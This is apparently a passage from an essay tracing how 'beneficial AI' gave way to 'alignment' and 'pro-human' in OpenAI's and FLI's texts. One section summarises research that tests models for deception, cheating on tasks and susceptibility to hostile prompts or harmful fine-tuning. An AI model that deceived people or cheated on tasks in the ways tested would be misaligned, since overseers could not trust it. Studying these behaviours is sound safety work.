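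In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, usually called the Partnership on AI. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote for DeepMind that the group would discuss ethical problems and recommend best practices. According to Fortune (2016), it did not intend to lobby governments. "Benefit" was part of the name of a discussion forum, so the word did not commit any of the companies to change a product.

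FLI was still pleased with the Partnership. Three of the Partnership's leaders, Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Horvitz and Francesca Rossi, had helped to plan the San Juan meeting. In *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, Conn (2016) called the Partnership "exciting" and replaced the companies' word "benefit" with "safe" in the headline.

OpenAI promised more in its 2018 Charter. It said its mission was to ensure that AGI, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if it helped others do so. It promised not to help anyone concentrate power unduly, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put another party's interests first. Humanity as a whole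 cannot go to court to enforce that duty, as the party owed it normally can.

The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would have a large say in whether a rival qualified. It could keep competing with a project that had a 60% chance of success in that period, for example, by judging that the project was not safety-conscious.

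OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed further safeguards that outsiders could check more easily. The company had capped its shareholders' returns, and a non-profit governed it and could override investors' interests.

### How the promise got shorter

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing, released in November 2025. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) then compared all nine of the company's filings. Every version contains the word "benefit" or a form of it, but the conditions around it changed.

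| OpenAI's text | Promise | Conditions stated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statement, 2015 | To "benefit humanity as a whole" | No need for financial return; distribution as wide as is safe |
| Charter, 2018 | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Duty to humanity first; no undue concentration of power; help for a careful rival close to AGI |
| Tax filings for 2022 and 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | No need for financial return; responsible deployment of safe technology |
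| Tax filing for 2024 | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | None |
| Principles, April 2026 | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Resistance to concentrated power; cooperation on serious safety problems before going further |

By then OpenAI had restructured, because investors had made $6.6 billion of funding conditional on it becoming a more ordinary company, in which they could hold shares with no cap on profits. The non-profit foundation kept 26% of the new company, less than Microsoft's 27%. Ebrahim concluded that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the words had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity", and it still mentioned safety when describing its mission online.

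The missing word is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the 2018 Charter already used the short version and nobody then took it as a retreat from safety. Ebrahim also argued, more convincingly, that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The new statement also dropped the phrase about being free of the need for financial return, which would have been hard to keep after the restructuring.

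The April 2026 document, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), kept the sentence about benefiting all of humanity and explained it under five headings, including democratization, empowerment and universal prosperity. In the account given by Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, people benefit from AI mainly by having it. He wanted to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible instead of leaving a few companies to control superintelligence. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the document with the Charter and found that it left out the clause about stepping aside for another project. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by that clause.

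In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) took the same idea further and promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They compared AI with electricity, which transformed ordinary life in the twentieth century as more people got access to it. They acknowledged that many of electricity's benefits arrived unevenly. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) had raised a similar worry the year before, in its report to the company on how to carry out its mission. People it consulted had told it that "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

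Critics can at least measure wide access by checking how many people have a system, what they pay and what the free version leaves out. But access is not the same as benefit. Someone who loses her job to AI is not necessarily better off because she can use the same AI at home, and what others do with it can harm people. Altman recognised this, and wrote that OpenAI must also minimise harm, including "corrosive societal effects".

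### A goal for the company or for the machine?

Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to care about good outcomes itself. OpenAI rejected a version of this idea when explaining its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, obeying developers and users within limits that OpenAI sets.

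In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should write the plan without insisting that the user first justify the business ethically. A machine trying to benefit humanity might well refuse, since tobacco kills many of its users. OpenAI wants the model to help because the company doesn't want to settle moral questions for everyone, which it would have to do if its models followed only the instructions it considered good for society.

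This reduces the danger of a machine with a mistaken idea of the good, which worried both Yudkowsky and Russell. But it also makes the benefit to humanity depend largely on what users ask for. OpenAI forbids help with catastrophic harm and some other serious dangers, whatever the user wants, but it does not have a rule for every case in which millions of reasonable requests together cause harm.

Some OpenAI researchers nevertheless tried to train models to be beneficial. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose traits they thought would contribute to good behaviour, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. They wrote realistic conversations in which it would be tempting to behave otherwise, for example by overstating a scientific conclusion. They then mixed a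 small amount of this material into a model's ordinary training and compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power.

The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered problems such as deception and cheating on tasks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its behaviour on subjects unrelated to health. It was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, though still easy to steer towards helpful behaviour. When the researchers deliberately trained models to give bad medical advice, the one with the beneficial traits was less affected. However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary training might account for some of the difference.

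Jagadeesh and colleagues gave "beneficial" a measurable meaning by scoring how well a model displayed traits they had selected. Russell's meaning depends instead on how well a person does with the machine compared with without it. A truthful and modest model will probably help people more than a dishonest one, but the score does not measure whether anyone is better off. The researchers acknowledged the limits of their list and did not claim that it settled which values AI should have.

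In October, OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec in a post called *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It based the new version on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI used "beneficial" in the title but did not make it one of the values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which is closer to what researchers mean by alignment.

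OpenAI now wanted its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the company admitted its models do not yet fully follow the document. The change may also be smaller than it looks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

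### Benefit as a reason to build AGI

Some critics accept OpenAI's original promise and accuse the company of breaking it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, describes OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. Others think talk of benefit has served the company's business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* adds in its full headline that the principles double as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. Altman himself wrote that buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue was relatively small followed from a belief in universal prosperity.

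A more basic complaint is that a promise to make AGI benefit everyone assumes that AGI will exist. A company that makes this promise can then present its own work on AGI as part of keeping it. In its Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for policy and safety would not be enough.

The open letter quotes a message Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed. He had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The message supports the company's account that the founders wanted to share the benefits, but it also shows that they decided to build the technology partly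 because they thought nobody could prevent it.

Whether the argument works depends on how likely AGI would be without the company. Suppose a careful developer's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 20% chance. If somebody is certain to build AGI, the careful developer halves the risk by getting there first. But if there is only a 40% chance that anyone else would build it, the risk without the careful developer is 8% (0.4 × 20%), and the careful developer raises it to 10% by building AGI. With these figures, even a developer that is sure to win the race reduces the danger by joining only if the chance that others would build AGI anyway is above 50%.

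OpenAI's leaders could reply that rivals have made that chance very high. This is much easier to argue in 2026 than in 2015, though OpenAI's own success helped to attract the rivals. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that the world should have an international organisation that can coordinate a slowdown when necessary. In the same plan, they set out to build an automated AI researcher and expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that they would need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. A critic will object that OpenAI is speeding up its own research while waiting for someone else to create a way to slow down.

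### FLI's last "beneficial" conference

In January 2019 FLI still counted the companies among its partners. It returned to Puerto Rico for the conference "Beneficial AGI 2019". In *Beneficial AGI 2019*, Gronlund (2019) welcomed all the groups that had appeared in the previous few years to make present and near-future AI "safe and beneficial". FLI now wanted to look further ahead. The conference's speakers included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and the Chinese company Tencent. FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) also lists Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic.

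The organisers had surveyed the participants and arranged panels on the questions that divided them most, including whether to build superintelligence, who or what should be in control, what should happen to humans and what goal civilisation should strive for. People who disagreed about all of this could attend a conference on beneficial AGI, because the name committed them only to wanting a good result, not to any of the disputed answers.

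In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, a position the companies did not share. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban rather than another temporary pause.

The one-sentence statement, given in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably". It does not contain the word "beneficial". In the accompanying announcement, FLI accused technology companies of pursuing a dangerous technology without guardrails or the public's consent, and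 said AI tools could instead bring about a "pro-human AI renaissance".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute reported nearly 65,000 signatures, including those of Russell, Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015 signatures, about twelve times the total for the 2015 letter.

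### Tegmark's two camps

In 2025 Tegmark wrote that people who worried about AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first, as safely as it can. The other thinks nobody should be racing to build it. Tegmark thought the first camp tended to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while the second wanted binding standards like those medicines must meet before they go on sale.

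In 2023, both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a short statement acknowledging the risk of extinction. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. He wrote that one of its main purposes was to make the public aware of the difference between the camps, because most people, including important decision-makers, thought everyone was simply for or against AI.

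Tegmark belongs to one of the camps, and his description of the other is a little unfair to some of its members. Altman and Pachocki's proposal for an international organisation, for example, goes beyond self-regulation. But he is a good source on what FLI was trying to do. In 2015 it needed a text that people could sign without settling their disagreements about superintelligence, whereas in 2025 it wanted one that would bring a disagreement into the open. The word "beneficial" suited the first purpose well but was useless for the second, because every chief executive who declined to sign would have said he was building beneficial AI.

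FLI still used some vague language. When some people asked why the statement left its terms undefined, Tegmark answered that legislators and experts could work out exact definitions once there was enough political will for a ban. But signatories now had to agree on an action, however loosely worded, as well as an aim.

### "Pro-human" and its signatories

In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel at FLI's invitation. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump. In March FLI published the result as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

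The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) starts with keeping humans in charge and avoiding the concentration of power, and its other headings concern human experience, liberty and responsibility. The preamble favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that increase what people can do. The declaration contrasts this with a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs. Signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

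FLI had invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events she had seen corporate interests dominate because of their size and money. Blue and Hogan made a similar complaint about Asilomar.

Anthony Aguirre denied that FLI was redoing the Asilomar principles. He described a darker situation, in which former colleagues now ran large corporations that were racing their rivals to AGI, and the American government, the only body that could have restrained them, was backing them instead. This is the closest FLI has come to explaining why it changed its allies, though Aguirre was not explaining a change of vocabulary.

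The guests agreed quickly, and even the least popular position had 94% support. At Asilomar, a principle had needed 90% support. Two very different groups had each agreed almost unanimously on a list of principles, which suggests that these figures depend a good deal on whom FLI invites and how it words the list.

FLI tested the Declaration on people it had not invited by surveying 1,004 likely American voters in February and asking them to choose between opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Nguyen reported 69% to 80% support for the Declaration's principles, with little difference between the parties. The method probably inflates support, because few people will choose a future in which machines replace humans when the alternative is one in which humans remain in charge.

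### Did "beneficial" lose its use?

FLI may have chosen "beneficial" to suit a coalition with the AI industry and dropped it when the coalition ended. The dates fit this explanation well. FLI used the word for its conferences in 2017 and 2019, when company researchers were on the programme, and "pro-human" for a declaration it drafted without them. The word had also become less distinctive by then. An organisation that wants to oppose OpenAI gains little by campaigning for AI that benefits humanity, because OpenAI has had that goal in its mission statement for years.

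No one at FLI is known to have said this, though, and some evidence suggests otherwise. FLI still describes its work as steering technology "towards benefitting life", so it has kept the idea for its own purpose while using other words in its campaigns. Both the industry's opponents and some people within it use the new words. Suleyman, who co-chaired the companies' Partnership in 2016 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, signed the Pro-Human Declaration. Microsoft has also drafted a "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" that ranks human control above capability, as THE Journal reported in September 2026.

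FLI's change of audience may explain the new wording better than its quarrel with the companies does. In 2015 FLI was speaking to AI researchers who felt accused, and it needed a word that credited them with good intentions. By 2026 it was speaking to teachers, churchgoers and voters, many of whom were afraid that machines would take their jobs or their children's attention. "Beneficial AI" describes a better product, while "pro-human" signals to these people that someone is on their side and hints that someone else is not. FLI's advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", makes the same appeal.

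The two explanations are compatible, since FLI sought a new audience partly because it had lost faith in the old one. "Pro-human" also shares a weakness with "beneficial", since hardly anyone will admit to being against either. The 2025 and 2026 texts differ from the earlier ones mostly in what FLI asks for, such as a prohibition, which it could have asked for under either name.

### Researchers settle on "alignment"

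Yudkowsky (2015) gave some of his reasons for preferring "alignment" in *AI alignment*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He defined the subject as how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea that people were still debating. In his list of key terms, he put "beneficial" on the same line as "value" and "goodness", so he evidently regarded it as another name for the same placeholder.

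Yudkowsky, who had coined "Friendly AI" and defended it the year before, listed it without comment, along with "robust and beneficial AI", as another name for the research problem. He objected to "control problem" and "AI safety", but not to either of these names.

He thought "control problem" could sound adversarial, as if people had to wrestle with a rocket already pointed in a bad direction, a picture of AI he had rejected in 2001. Bostrom could have answered that "control" accurately describes the situation if designers fail, which is when control matters most.

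Yudkowsky objected that "AI safety" made good outcomes sound like a separate subject, when engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety". Russell made the same comparison at Asilomar in January 2017, the month in which Yudkowsky last updated the entry, and it is unclear whether either took it from the other. Russell hoped that "AI" would eventually need no qualifier, while Yudkowsky wanted a word for the part of AI design that points the machine in the right direction.

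Aviation and nuclear power weaken the comparison, because engineers in both fields treat safety as a specialty and designers still think about it. A separate name can also help a subject get money, staff and a place in a company's organisation chart.

The LessWrong wiki's *AI alignment* page, last edited in February 2025, repeats Yudkowsky's text almost word for word. Someone probably just copied the entry, since the page also keeps his long-outdated remark that no good introductory article on the field exists. The page is therefore not good evidence that researchers still found his reasons persuasive.

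The programme of FLI's 2019 conference is a better guide to the words researchers used. Although the event was called "Beneficial AGI", Russell's "Provably beneficial AI" was the only talk with "beneficial" in its title. Jan Leike of DeepMind spoke on "scalable agent alignment" and Rohin Shah of Russell's centre on "AGI safety research agendas". The programme listed the technical sessions under "Technical Safety". The word "friendly" appeared once, describing a debate ("4-way friendly debate") rather than AI.

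OpenAI's researchers later used "beneficial" and "alignment" together. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on "beneficial" traits, described the improvement as "alignment" and published the work on the company's alignment blog. "Alignment" was originally the preferred term of a small institute that feared what large companies might build. By 2026 a department inside one of those companies used it to describe its own work, so campaigners could no longer use the word to show which side they were on.

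In its statement setting conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence, FLI returned to the ideas of safety and control, which Yudkowsky had criticised as names for the field. Russell signed the statement six years after giving a talk in Puerto Rico on provably beneficial AI.
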